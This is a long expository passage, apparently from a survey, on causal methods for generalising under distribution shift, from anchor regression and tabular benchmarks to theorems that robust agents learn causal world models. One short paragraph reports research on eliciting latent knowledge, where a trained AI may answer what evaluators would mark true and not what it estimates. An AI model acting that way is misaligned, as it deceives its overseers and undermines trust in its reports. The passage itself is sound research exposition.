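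*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) addresses a different weakness, the fact that the right kind of invariance depends on the causal structure. Under label shift, for example, IRM's condition would rule out a useful medical test because the chance of disease given a positive result differs between environments. The method considers three conditions: the features are independent of the environment given Y, Y is independent of the environment given the features, and the features are independent of the environment without conditioning on anything. It measures how badly a representation violates each condition and gives most weight to the one the representation can satisfy while still predicting well. Behnam and Wang prove that this identifies the right structure if the environments are diverse enough and the structure is one of three that they define,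 so users must still justify that list of candidates.

### Anchor regression

These methods aim to protect against shifts of any size, and in the two-input example this doubles the error when nothing changes. Anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler, Nicolai Meinshausen, Peter Bühlmann and Jonas Peters introduced in 2018, offers a compromise for linear models. It uses an observed variable A, the anchor, which comes from outside the system and shifts its variables, such as an indicator of the hospital. The method splits the prediction error into the part that a linear function of A can predict and the remainder, and minimises

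mean square of the remainder + γ × mean square of the part predicted by A.

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. For larger γ, the solution minimises the worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as the anchor's, up to √γ times as large as those in training.

Suppose the effect is X₂ = Y + A + M, where M has variance 1 and A is +1 in one of two equally common environments and −1 in the other. Anchor regression then gives X₂ a weight of 1/(2 + γ) and X₁ the rest.

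| Predictor | Weight on X₂ | Error at A = ±1 | Error at A = ±2 | Error at A = ±6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 4.56 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 4) | 1/6 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.72 |
| Causal predictor | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With γ = 4, the method loses a little accuracy in training but has the lowest error of the three when the shift doubles. The user must choose γ by guessing how large future shifts will be. The guarantee also does not cover changes unlike those the anchor produced in training, such as X₂ becoming −Y plus noise.

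### Finding the variables first

The goal of causal representation learning is to recover causal variables, and often the graph connecting them, from raw inputs such as images. The usual model assumes that hidden variables Z follow an SCM and that an unknown function turns them into the observed data. A method succeeds if it recovers each variable, even if the order and scale of the variables differ from the original.

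Unlabelled data from one environment are not enough for this. If Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables, then so are (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2. A model built on either pair can generate the same images, but setting Z₁ to zero is a different intervention from setting (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 to zero. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, make the same point about trained classifiers. It is possible to re-encode a network's features and adjust its final layers without changing any prediction. An intervention on "feature 3" therefore has no definite meaning until something fixes what feature 3 represents.

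Cheng and Li also argue that invariant features can be irrelevant to the prediction, since a camera artefact can be the same in every domain. They divide a representation into segments and replace one at a time to test whether correct predictions stay correct. This shows what the classifier relies on, which may differ from what causes the label. A classifier that recognised cows by green pasture would also make errors when its background segment was replaced.

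Interventions on the hidden variables can make them identifiable. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, consider a linear SCM whose variables are observed only through a linear mixture. They prove that one intervention on each hidden variable is sufficient, and that if any variable lacks one, different models can fit the data equally well. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, allow nonlinear mechanisms and mixtures. Their general result requires two different interventions on each variable, both of which cut it off from its causes, along with technical conditions. The learner need not know which variable each intervention changed. However, few image or text datasets include such a complete set of interventions.

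Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested methods of this kind on a physical system in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*. They used an optical experiment that meets the field's core assumptions and whose inputs are known because the experimenters control them. The methods had to recover these inputs from the resulting measurements, which included camera images. None succeeded, and most also failed on a simpler synthetic version of the data. Some methods relied on assumptions about how the inputs produce the images, and these assumptions did not hold in the real experiment.

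## Tests of causal predictors on real data

In survey answers and medical records, each column already has a meaning, so researchers do not have to recover the variables from raw inputs. They often also know which variables cause the outcome. When they do, they can test the invariance argument directly by training one predictor on the causes and another on every column, then comparing the two in a new environment.

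Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, ran this test on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. On every task, a predictor that used every column did at least as well in the new environment as one restricted to causes.

Causal methods had already done poorly on images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a test suite called DomainBed and compared nine training algorithms on seven datasets, each with several environments. Carefully tuned ERM did as well as the best of the others on every dataset. Nastl and Hardt, by contrast, mainly compared sets of inputs.

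### Sorting the inputs

Most of the 16 tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular datasets that divide naturally into environments. In the income task, the environments are US regions, with New England held out for testing. In the unemployment task they are education levels, and in the diabetes task they are racial groups.

Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs of each task with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. They called an input causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for. The larger "arguably causal" set also includes inputs that may be effects as well as causes, and inputs that plausibly affect the outcome. Anti-causal inputs are almost certainly effects of the outcome. The diabetes task has 25 inputs:

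| Set | Inputs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, former smoking, marital status |
| Arguably causal (includes the causal set) | 17 | Obesity, diet, exercise, current smoking |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, heart disease, stroke, health insurance |

Obesity is only arguably causal. It raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Health insurance counts as anti-causal because the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to buy it.

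For each set of inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, including tree ensembles and neural networks. They tuned each kind on data from the training environments and then measured its accuracy in the new environment. They trained 42,000 models for the main comparison and another 460,000 for robustness checks.

### All inputs against causal inputs

In all 16 tasks, models trained on every input had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training environments and the new one. Models trained on the arguably causal set also did at least as well as those trained on the smaller causal set in all 16 tasks. In seven tasks, models trained on the causal set did little more than predict the most common answer.

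Accuracy alone is a slightly unfair test, because under the invariance argument a causal predictor should be stable but may be less accurate in training. But the causal predictors were no more stable. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less for models using all inputs than for models using the causal set. Accuracy fell less with the causal set only in predicting hospital deaths, where those models simply predicted the majority outcome. In 15 tasks, the falls were indistinguishable between models using all inputs and models using the arguably causal set.

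In all five tasks with anti-causal inputs, adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new environment. This is surprising because an intervention can change how an effect depends on the outcome, which should make anti-causal inputs the most dangerous kind. Used alone, they predicted no better than a constant answer in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one.

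IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods were tested on the eight tasks with enough training environments, and none of them improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs on any of these tasks. Algorithms that look for causes in the data did not help either. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt report results for it, and the PC algorithm, which infers a graph from independences, did so in four of 14. PC identified weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly an effect.

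The sorting surely contains some mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with single inputs removed or added. They also tried 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task. Subsets beat the full set only on ASSISTments, the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. The improvement came from leaving out the skill that the question tests. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so this exception is not evidence for causal selection. Nastl and Hardt do not explain it.

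### Why the causal inputs did not win

As Nastl and Hardt acknowledge, their results do not contradict the theorems about causal predictors. The theorems assume that the data include all of the outcome's causal parents, that the outcome's mechanism stays the same and that the other mechanisms may change by any amount. Real datasets can depart from these assumptions.

The shifts in the real data may be too mild for causal predictors to do better. In the earlier example with one cause and one effect, the noise in the effect had to triple before the causal predictor was more accurate. Nastl and Hardt also found in simulations that causal inputs give the best accuracy only after a strong shift.

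Some parents of Y may be missing from the data. Suppose Y = X₁ + H + N, where H is an unrecorded cause and all three terms are independent with mean zero and variance 1. A recorded variable X₂ = H + M, where M is independent noise with mean zero and variance 1, does not affect Y but carries information about H. The best linear predictor that uses only the recorded cause X₁ has a mean squared error of 2, and adding X₂ reduces it to 1.5. If the mean of H rises by 2 in a new environment, the errors become 6 and 2.5. The predictor that includes X₂ is more accurate in both environments, and its error rises less, because X₂ lets it account for part of the change in H.

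The recorded causes may also be weak predictors. For income, the causal set is age, sex, race and place of birth. A model restricted to it cannot use occupation, education or working hours, which Nastl and Hardt classify as arguably causal because income may also influence them. For hospital deaths, the causal set has five of the 7,491 inputs. Weak causes probably explain much of why the strict causal set failed, since so many of its models gave nearly the same answer for every case. They explain less about the arguably causal set. Its models usually lost no more accuracy after the shift than those using all the inputs, but selecting inputs this way did not make them more stable.

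Finally, the environments may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. If the new environment only reweights combinations of inputs, the chance of each outcome given all the inputs stays the same, and so does the best prediction for each person. Ordinary training with enough data will find that prediction, and there is no reason to discard any input. This argument does not cover label shift, where the weights depend on the outcome.

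A causal predictor has no guarantee of generalising if the mechanism of the outcome changes. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had a much smaller effect in California, and cite Cartwright's view that causal regularities often hold only locally. Nobody knows the true SCMs behind the 16 tasks, so we can't tell from the data how much each of these explanations contributes.

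### Benchmarks that do not punish shortcuts

Some researchers reply that the usual benchmarks are the wrong test. Across many models, accuracy in a new environment often rises almost linearly with accuracy in the training environments, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If shortcuts were harmful in the new environment, the models that relied on them most would gain accuracy in training but lose it in the new environment, which would break the pattern.

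Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. They show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the idea informally: the non-causal correlation must reverse or become sufficiently noisy in the new environment. The coloured digits meet this condition because the correlation between colour and label reverses in the test.

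Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, another benchmark collection. Most showed accuracy on the line, which would explain why ERM does so well on them. The researchers recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation sharply. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. Such a model could miss untreated patients, who are the ones a diagnostic system most needs to find.

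ERM can be much less accurate than other methods on benchmarks with strong shortcuts. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that its method improved on ERM's accuracy by 38.9% on Waterbirds, where the background is misleading, and by 49.5% on the face dataset CelebA. The method uses unlabelled data from the target and does not select causes, so these results do not show that causal selection would produce similar gains. Several other methods did worse than ERM on the same benchmarks.

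The choice of training environments matters too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) used versions of the coloured digits where the correlation between colour and label reversed only in the test, and the standard methods failed. Adding a training environment with a reversed correlation brought their worst accuracy much closer to their typical accuracy. Ordinary training may therefore be enough if the training data include examples where the shortcut fails.

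This reply is a good reason to doubt that DomainBed can be used to identify which methods resist shortcuts. It is a weaker objection to the results of Nastl and Hardt. Their environments reflect real differences between groups of people, and if such differences rarely cause shortcuts to fail, that is useful to know. Researchers can compare remedies on a benchmark chosen because ERM fails on it, but they can't use it to estimate how often ERM fails in practice.

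Averages over a whole test set may also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches the new environment for examples on which the models most accurate in the training environment do worst. The subsets it found sometimes made up more than half of the test set. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or conditions of the lining around the lungs.

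A search for subsets of patients on which good models fail will almost always find some, so finding them proves little. The result is more convincing because the subsets are large and some correspond to recognisable medical conditions. A hospital that chose the model with the best average performance could choose badly for many of its patients. The failures do not by themselves show that a causal predictor would have done better on those patients.

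### Gains from causal methods

Nastl and Hardt point to two medical tasks where earlier research suggests that causal methods can help. One is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, where the asthma policy described earlier no longer protects patients. The other is predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. In both tasks, researchers can identify the mechanism that changes, which is rarely possible when the environments are regions or racial groups.

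Anchor regression, which limits reliance on unstable inputs without excluding them, has modestly improved predictions on intensive-care data. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) predicted patients' creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. They used the dataset each patient came from as the anchor and tested the models on data from hospitals outside the training set. A version based on tree ensembles reduced the mean squared error by around 1% on four datasets and around 3% on a paediatric one, whose patients differed most from those in training. The linear version reduced it by 1% to 3% on three datasets.

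*CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it builds new inputs from existing columns. On US census data, its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a method that builds inputs from correlations did worse than using the raw columns. In artificial shifts that left the mechanisms unchanged, CAFE lost about a quarter to a third as much performance as the strongest correlation-based methods, but such shifts favour causal methods by design. CAFE uses the graph only as a soft guide, so its success does not contradict the failure of strict causal selection in the 16 tasks.

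### Choosing with a few labelled cases

A developer who can label a few cases from the target can use them to choose between a predictor that uses only the causal inputs and one that uses the full set. With n such cases, the developer can choose among k candidate predictors if the others' errors exceed the best one's by about log(k)/n. Kostin and colleagues studied when partial causal knowledge helps in this situation, and their formal version of the skin-cancer example shows how the size of a shift affects this gap in error.

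In that model, the outcome is the sum of two causes and noise, and it has two symptoms. Every noise term has variance 1. In the target, the equations for both causes and for one symptom each gain an added constant t, while the equation for the other symptom stays the same. The mean squared errors in the target are as follows:

| Inputs | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes and both symptoms | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
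| Both causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One cause | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 |

The full set is best until t reaches about 1.2, and it beats the two causes alone until t reaches about 2.4. The last row uses an incomplete set of causes. If the source data come from two environments that differ only in the first cause, invariant causal prediction returns that cause alone. The variable it returns is indeed a cause, but the resulting predictor is the worst in the table.

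At t = 1, the full set beats the set with the stable symptom by 0.06, so a developer would need roughly 18 target cases to tell them apart, ignoring constants in the theory. At t = 3, the gap is 0.83 and a handful of cases would be enough. Large shifts are therefore the easiest to adapt to, because the developer needs fewer cases to rule out the candidates that no longer work.

Kostin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of a specific procedure for linear regression:

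1. Train the candidates on the source data, and split the target cases into two halves.
2. Fit a new predictor on the first half alone, and discard every candidate whose predictions differ too much from it. If none survives, use the new predictor.
3. On the second half, combine the surviving candidates into a weighted average that favours those with low errors. Discard any candidate that is too far from this average, and repeat until nothing more drops out.

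The second step protects against doing much worse than a predictor that ignores the source data. The third step finds the best candidate, or one nearly as good, if the gaps in error are large enough. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target cases may require a gap of about √(log(k)/n). With k = 512 candidates and n = 60 target cases, that gap is 0.32, while the procedure needs a gap of 0.10, again ignoring constants. The guarantee also requires a minimum number of target cases, which grows slightly faster than the number of inputs.

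Kostin and colleagues' lower bound assumes two candidates, unlimited source data and a gap of Δ between the candidates' errors. If n is smaller than some constant divided by Δ, then for any algorithm there are situations where, with at least a fixed probability, its error exceeds that of the best possible linear predictor by at least Δ/8. This is because two targets that favour different candidates can produce samples too similar to distinguish. The proof covers only two candidates, so it is still an open question whether the factor log(k) is necessary when there are more.

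One test of the procedure used a light tunnel, a physical apparatus with a lamp, polarising filters and sensors whose causal graph is known. The task was to predict one sensor's reading from other measurements after an intervention absent from the source data. The predictor trained on the pooled source data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The procedure had a low error with few target cases, and with more cases it did better than picking the best-scoring candidate.

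In a second experiment, the task was to predict the lamp's brightness from camera images. ERM, IRM and a third method produced almost the same predictor from three source environments, and all had high errors in the target environment. Only the new procedure successfully used the target cases to move between the best source predictor and one trained on the target.

A third experiment used gene activity in human cells. Invariant causal prediction rejected every set of inputs, probably because many unrecorded genes affect the recorded ones. Kostin and colleagues therefore used all 512 subsets of nine genes as candidates. This list contained no causal knowledge, so any improvement would come from the labelled target cases.

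### Markov boundaries in tabular prediction

A causal graph can also guide prediction when the training and test data come from the same distribution. The Markov boundary of an outcome consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. If a disease and a recent vaccination can both produce a positive test, knowing about the vaccination helps a doctor interpret the test. Once the variables in the boundary are known, the other variables add no information about the outcome, provided that there are no hidden common causes and faithfulness holds.

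Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary for Tabular Prediction*, tested whether restricting a model to the boundary improves its predictions. They generated 3,450 tasks from synthetic SCMs, with 40 to 1,000 inputs and 1,000 cases each. The graph was the same in training and testing, so the experiment measures the cost of unnecessary columns and says nothing about robustness to a shift. With the true boundary, the median reduction in root mean squared error depended heavily on the type of model:

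| Model | Median reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 35% |
| Neural network | 24% |
| TabICL (pretrained on synthetic tables) | 18% |
| TabPFN (pretrained on synthetic tables) | 12% |
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 4% |
| LASSO (regression that drops weak inputs) | 2% |

Extra columns do harm because a model must estimate their effects from limited data. For ordinary linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise of variance σ², using p inputs and n cases adds σ²p/(n − p − 1) to the expected squared error. With σ² = 1 and 1,000 cases, 50 inputs add 0.05 and 500 inputs add 1.00. XGBoost and LASSO already ignore many useless columns, so limiting them to the boundary helps little. This may be another reason using every column did so little harm in the 16 real tasks, where tree ensembles were among the models.

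Wan and colleagues then replaced the true boundary with estimates from three causal discovery algorithms, and most of the benefit disappeared. One algorithm could not finish within the computing budget on any task with 100 inputs. None could handle more than 200 inputs, where the true boundary helps most. At 200 inputs, the best algorithm's estimates improved ridge regression in 98.9% of tasks but TabPFN in only 37.4%.

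The estimates often omitted members of the boundary, which usually does more harm than including a useless column. The harm from a useless column shrinks as the data grow, but more cases cannot restore the information in a missing variable. For TabPFN, Wan and colleagues' fitted model predicted an improvement over using every column only when a selection included at least roughly 80% of the boundary. A developer who is unsure of the graph should therefore usually keep a doubtful column if no shift is likely. If a shift may change that column's mechanism, keeping it can do more harm than dropping it.

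## Whether a system that adapts to many shifts must have learned a causal model

In the 16 real tasks, predictors that ignored the difference between causes and effects could still do well, but each task tested only one kind of shift. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider a system that does well after a very wide range of shifts. They prove that anyone who knew how it would act after every shift in that range could work out an approximate causal model of its environment. The proof assumes nothing about the system's architecture or training. Transportability theory, by contrast, starts from causal assumptions, so it cannot be used to show whether a system could adapt without them.

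### Decisions, shifts and regret

An agent here is any system that makes a decision to obtain a high reward, including a classifier, whose decision is a label. Richens and Everitt describe the agent's task with a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with two special nodes. The decision node D has incoming arrows from the variables that the agent observes. The utility node U gives the reward as a function of U's direct causes. The remaining nodes are ordinary variables, which must include every common cause of any two of them.

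A policy gives the probability of each decision for each possible observation. Its regret, δ, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

The shifts are local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone, for example by fixing it, adding a constant or swapping 0 and 1. A mixture chooses among several local interventions at random, with given probabilities. Other soft interventions may be impossible in some graphs. For example, Y cannot be made to depend on X if Y already causes X, because the graph would then contain a cycle. Local interventions are possible in every graph, so the proof can use them without assuming any knowledge of the graph to be recovered. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, in restating the theorem, that the agent must also do well when some of its inputs are masked.

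Richens and Everitt make two main assumptions:

- No mediation: the decision does not affect any variable that in turn affects the utility. Weather forecasting satisfies this, because a forecast does not change the weather, but driving a car does not.
- Domain dependence: no single policy is best for every distribution of the variables. If one were, an agent could follow it everywhere without knowing anything about its environment.

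### Recovering a hidden probability

Suppose an agent must guess a hidden bit X, which equals 1 with probability p. It earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With probability q the environment sets X to 0, and the agent knows q. X is then 1 with probability (1 − q)p, so the best guess is 1 as long as this exceeds 1/2. The best guess flips to 0 at

q = 1 − 1/(2p).

An observer who does not know p can find it by asking what the agent would guess at different values of q. If the guess flips at q = 0.375, then p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. If p is below 1/2, the agent already guesses 0 at q = 0, so the observer uses an intervention that sets X to 1 instead.

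The same method works for other utility functions, provided that the observer knows them. Let Δ be the unknown advantage of one decision over another in the environment of interest. Let Δ′ be its advantage after an intervention that fixes every variable, which the observer can calculate from the utility function. If that intervention happens with probability q, the best decision flips when

(1 − q)Δ + qΔ′ = 0,

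so the flip reveals Δ. For the hidden bit, Δ = 2p − 1 and Δ′ = −1.

The observer can estimate p less precisely if the agent is imperfect. If p = 0.8 and the agent's regret is at most 0.1, its guess could flip anywhere between q = 0.31 and q = 0.44, and the observer's estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. If the regret is at most 0.01, the estimate would be between 0.79 and 0.81.

### Which way an arrow points

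Now suppose there are two bits, X and Y, and the agent must guess Y without seeing X. X is 1 in 80% of the records, and Y agrees with X 90% of the time, whatever the value of X. Y is therefore 1 in 74% of the records. These records fit both X → Y and Y → X.

The observer asks what the agent would guess if somebody set X to 0. If X causes Y, then Y is 1 with probability 0.1, and the best guess is 0. If Y causes X, the intervention does not affect Y, and the best guess is still 1. In other cases, the best guess might be the same for both graphs. The observer then uses flips to measure the probability of Y = 1 under do(X = 0) and under do(X = 1). If the two probabilities differ, X affects Y.

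To find direct causes, the observer changes one variable at a time and holds the others fixed. The observer can then work backwards from the utility. Suppose a third variable W affects Y only through X, and the observer has already found that Y agrees with X 90% of the time. If r is the probability that X = 1 after somebody sets W to 1, then Y is 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.8r. If the agent's flips imply that this probability is 0.66, then r is 0.7, so the observer has learned how W affects X even though the agent only guesses Y.

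### The three theorems

Under the two assumptions, Richens and Everitt prove the following for almost all environments:

- **Exact recovery.** The optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility.
- **Approximate recovery.** If the agent's regret is at most δ after every such shift, its policies determine each conditional probability P(v | pa) to within an error that is zero at δ = 0 and grows linearly while δ is small. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it may omit arrows whose effects are about as small as δ.

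They also prove a converse without the two assumptions. A causal model that includes all common causes is enough to find an optimal policy after any soft intervention, for any utility function of the model's variables. If the model's probabilities are off by at most a small ε, the regret grows linearly with ε.

The exceptions to exact recovery have measure zero, as in the causal hierarchy theorem. In one exception, X affects only the variance of Y, and expected utility depends only on the mean of Y. Changing X then never changes the best decision, so the agent's policies contain no information about X.

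These results imply that limits on causal discovery also limit generalisation. A learner that has only the records of X and Y cannot be sure of predicting Y well after somebody sets X to 0, because the records are consistent both with X causing Y and with Y causing X. Unlabelled data from the new environment can sometimes help. For example, if somebody has intervened on Y and the distribution of X has changed as well, Y must affect X. Richens and Everitt therefore say that training on many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the agent cannot learn one that its training data do not determine.

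They tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two possible decisions and two hidden binary variables, one of which could cause the other. For example, the variables might be diseases that a doctor can cure but not observe, and the decision whether to prescribe a painkiller. If curing one disease changes how common the other is, the doctor's best prescribing policy may change, and that change can reveal which disease causes the other. With a regret bound of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the correct graph in about 90% of the environments, compared with about 50% for guessing the direction at random.

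The simulation calculated the best decision from the true model and chose at random whenever the regret bound allowed either decision. This is evidence that the procedure tolerates imperfect agents. Because the simulation used no trained agents, it is not evidence that training produces agents robust enough for the procedure to work.

### How much robustness the theorems require

The agent must have low regret after every local intervention on every variable that affects the utility, including variables it cannot observe. Robustness to fewer shifts may require much less causal knowledge. In the hospital example, the predictor that uses treatment and severity stays accurate under any new treatment policy. Its forecasts contain the four recovery rates but no information about how the doctors choose treatments. The forecasts would be the same if treatment affected severity rather than severity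 affecting treatment.

A few shifts can also leave a probability uncertain. Suppose we know only that the agent guessing the hidden bit optimally chooses 1 at q = 0.2 and 0 at q = 0.5. Its choice then flips somewhere between these values, so p could be anything from 0.625 to 1. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts still contain some causal knowledge, but their theorems do not establish how much or which parts. A model that performs well on one held-out region, as in the 16 tasks, may therefore have learned very little about causes.

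The theorems also assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. An agent guessing the hidden bit without knowing q would have to use the same policy in every environment, and no single policy is good at both q = 0 and q = 1. Richens and Everitt argue that knowing the shift only makes the task easier, so an uninformed agent needs any knowledge that an informed one needs. This is correct for an uninformed agent that achieves low regret everywhere, but many uninformed agents cannot, and the theorems imply nothing about what those agents have learned. An ordinary classifier, which receives only its usual inputs after a shift, will often be one of them.

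Two papers from 2026 study agents that must work out the shift themselves. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, the agent observes only its own history, so any information about its current environment has to be in its memory. Ceriscioli and Mohan study planning under distribution shifts, using a planner that keeps a joint probability distribution over the current state and the possible environments. They prove that the best achievable value over a finite number of steps is still a piecewise linear and convex function of these probabilities. Standard planning algorithms rely on this property, so they can be adapted to an unknown shift.

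### What it means to have learned a model

The theorems are about an agent's policies, not its internal workings. For the hidden bit, the rule "guess 1 if q is below 0.375, otherwise guess 0" is optimal. The rule does not include p, but anyone who knows the utility function can calculate from the rule that p is 0.8. A large table listing the best decision for every shift would also satisfy the theorems. Here, "has learned a causal model" means that the model can be computed from the policies. Showing that the agent stores the model in a recognisable form, or uses it to reach decisions, requires other evidence. Richens, Abel and colleagues make the same point about a related theorem of theirs in *General agents contain world models* (2025). That theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it.

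Even so, the result is stronger than the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which people often cite for the claim that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, that theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret the policy as a model, but it could be to take the same action whatever happens. For example, if a room is best kept warm by leaving the heater on all the time, a heater with no sensor is a good regulator.

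Domain dependence excludes this case, because no single policy can be best after every shift. *Math for AI safety* makes a similar point about a thermostat, which reaches its target temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. If someone reversed the wiring so that the "on" signal cooled the room, the thermostat would make the room colder and colder. An agent that still succeeded after all such changes would need to track what each mechanism does.

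Recovering a model by testing an agent's decisions is also different from asking the agent what it believes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an agent the same way, as a map from shifts to policies. They prove that no training method that gives feedback only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the training feedback is correct.

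In one example, developers train an AI system to answer questions about the weather from station reports with no sunshine measurements. The trained system might give its own best estimate of the sunshine, or it might give the answer that the evaluators would mark as true. Both kinds of system can score perfectly in training but give different answers when the evaluators are mistaken.

### Agents whose actions change the environment

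The no-mediation assumption excludes most control problems. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that a causal model can still be recovered without it. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives the example of an agent that controls a lawn sprinkler. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and it receives a reward if the grass is wet but a penalty for using the sprinkler. Its decision affects the utility directly, through the penalty, and indirectly, through whether the grass is wet.

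The recovery algorithm again searches for points where the agent's decision flips. In the paper's worked example, the agent's decision D affects a variable B, and the observer wants to know whether B affects another variable A. The agent earns a reward when D equals A. Under do(B = 0), the agent chooses 0, but it switches to 1 when the probability that a second intervention sets A to 1 reaches 2/7. The probability that A is 0 under do(B = 0) is therefore 0.5/(5/7) = 0.7. The corresponding probability under do(B = 1) is 0.1, so B causes A.

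This version of the algorithm requires the observer to know in advance the utility function, the list of variables, the arrows around the decision node, and the mechanisms of the variables that the decision directly affects. For the sprinkler, that includes how likely the grass is to be wet with and without rain and watering. The algorithm can then recover how the chance of rain depends on the month. It does not discover the mechanism by which the agent changes its environment, because the observer has to supply it. The algorithm also assumes that the agent's policies are exactly optimal.

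If several agents share an environment, the policies of one robust agent can be enough for an observer to recover the whole model and then calculate the best policies for the others. In AIhub's *Causal models for decision systems an interview with Matteo Ceriscioli* (2026), Ceriscioli suggests using adaptable agents as a source for causal discovery, in addition to records and experiments. This would be most useful when an agent has already been trained in an environment that researchers cannot easily experiment on. They would still have to be confident that the agent is robust, and testing that directly would require intervening in the same environment.

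### Agents that reach many goals

Richens and colleagues study a different kind of generality, in which the environment stays the same but the goals vary. The agent observes the complete state of the environment, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps that the agent must complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance.

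To estimate P, the observer gives the agent a choice between two goals. It can try action a in state s many times and end up in s′ at most k times, or do the same and end up in s′ more than k times. It has to commit to one of these goals at the start. For small k a competent agent chooses "more than k", and for large k it chooses "at most k". If there are 100 tries and the choice flips near k = 70, P is about 0.7. The error in the estimate is at most

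√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 201, this is about 0.05. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9) gives the same precision if n is 1,801. Competence at long tasks therefore requires accurate knowledge of the environment, even if the agent usually fails. If an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices may show which action is more likely to succeed, but Richens and colleagues prove that those choices place no limit on any individual probability.

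Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random actions in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training data could reach longer goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal length the agents could handle. At every goal length, the agents failed completely on some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The recovery method still worked well because their average regret was low.

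The recovered probabilities describe the effects of the agent's own actions, but they don't always determine the causal relations within a state. Suppose each state consists of two bits, and at every step X is a new coin flip and Y copies X with a 10% error rate. The transition probabilities would be the same if Y were the coin flip and X the copy. An agent could therefore pursue every goal optimally without knowing whether fixing X would change Y. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

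Later papers weaken the assumptions about the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. The error still falls as 1/√n, but the estimate from a randomised agent is less accurate than the estimate from a deterministic one.

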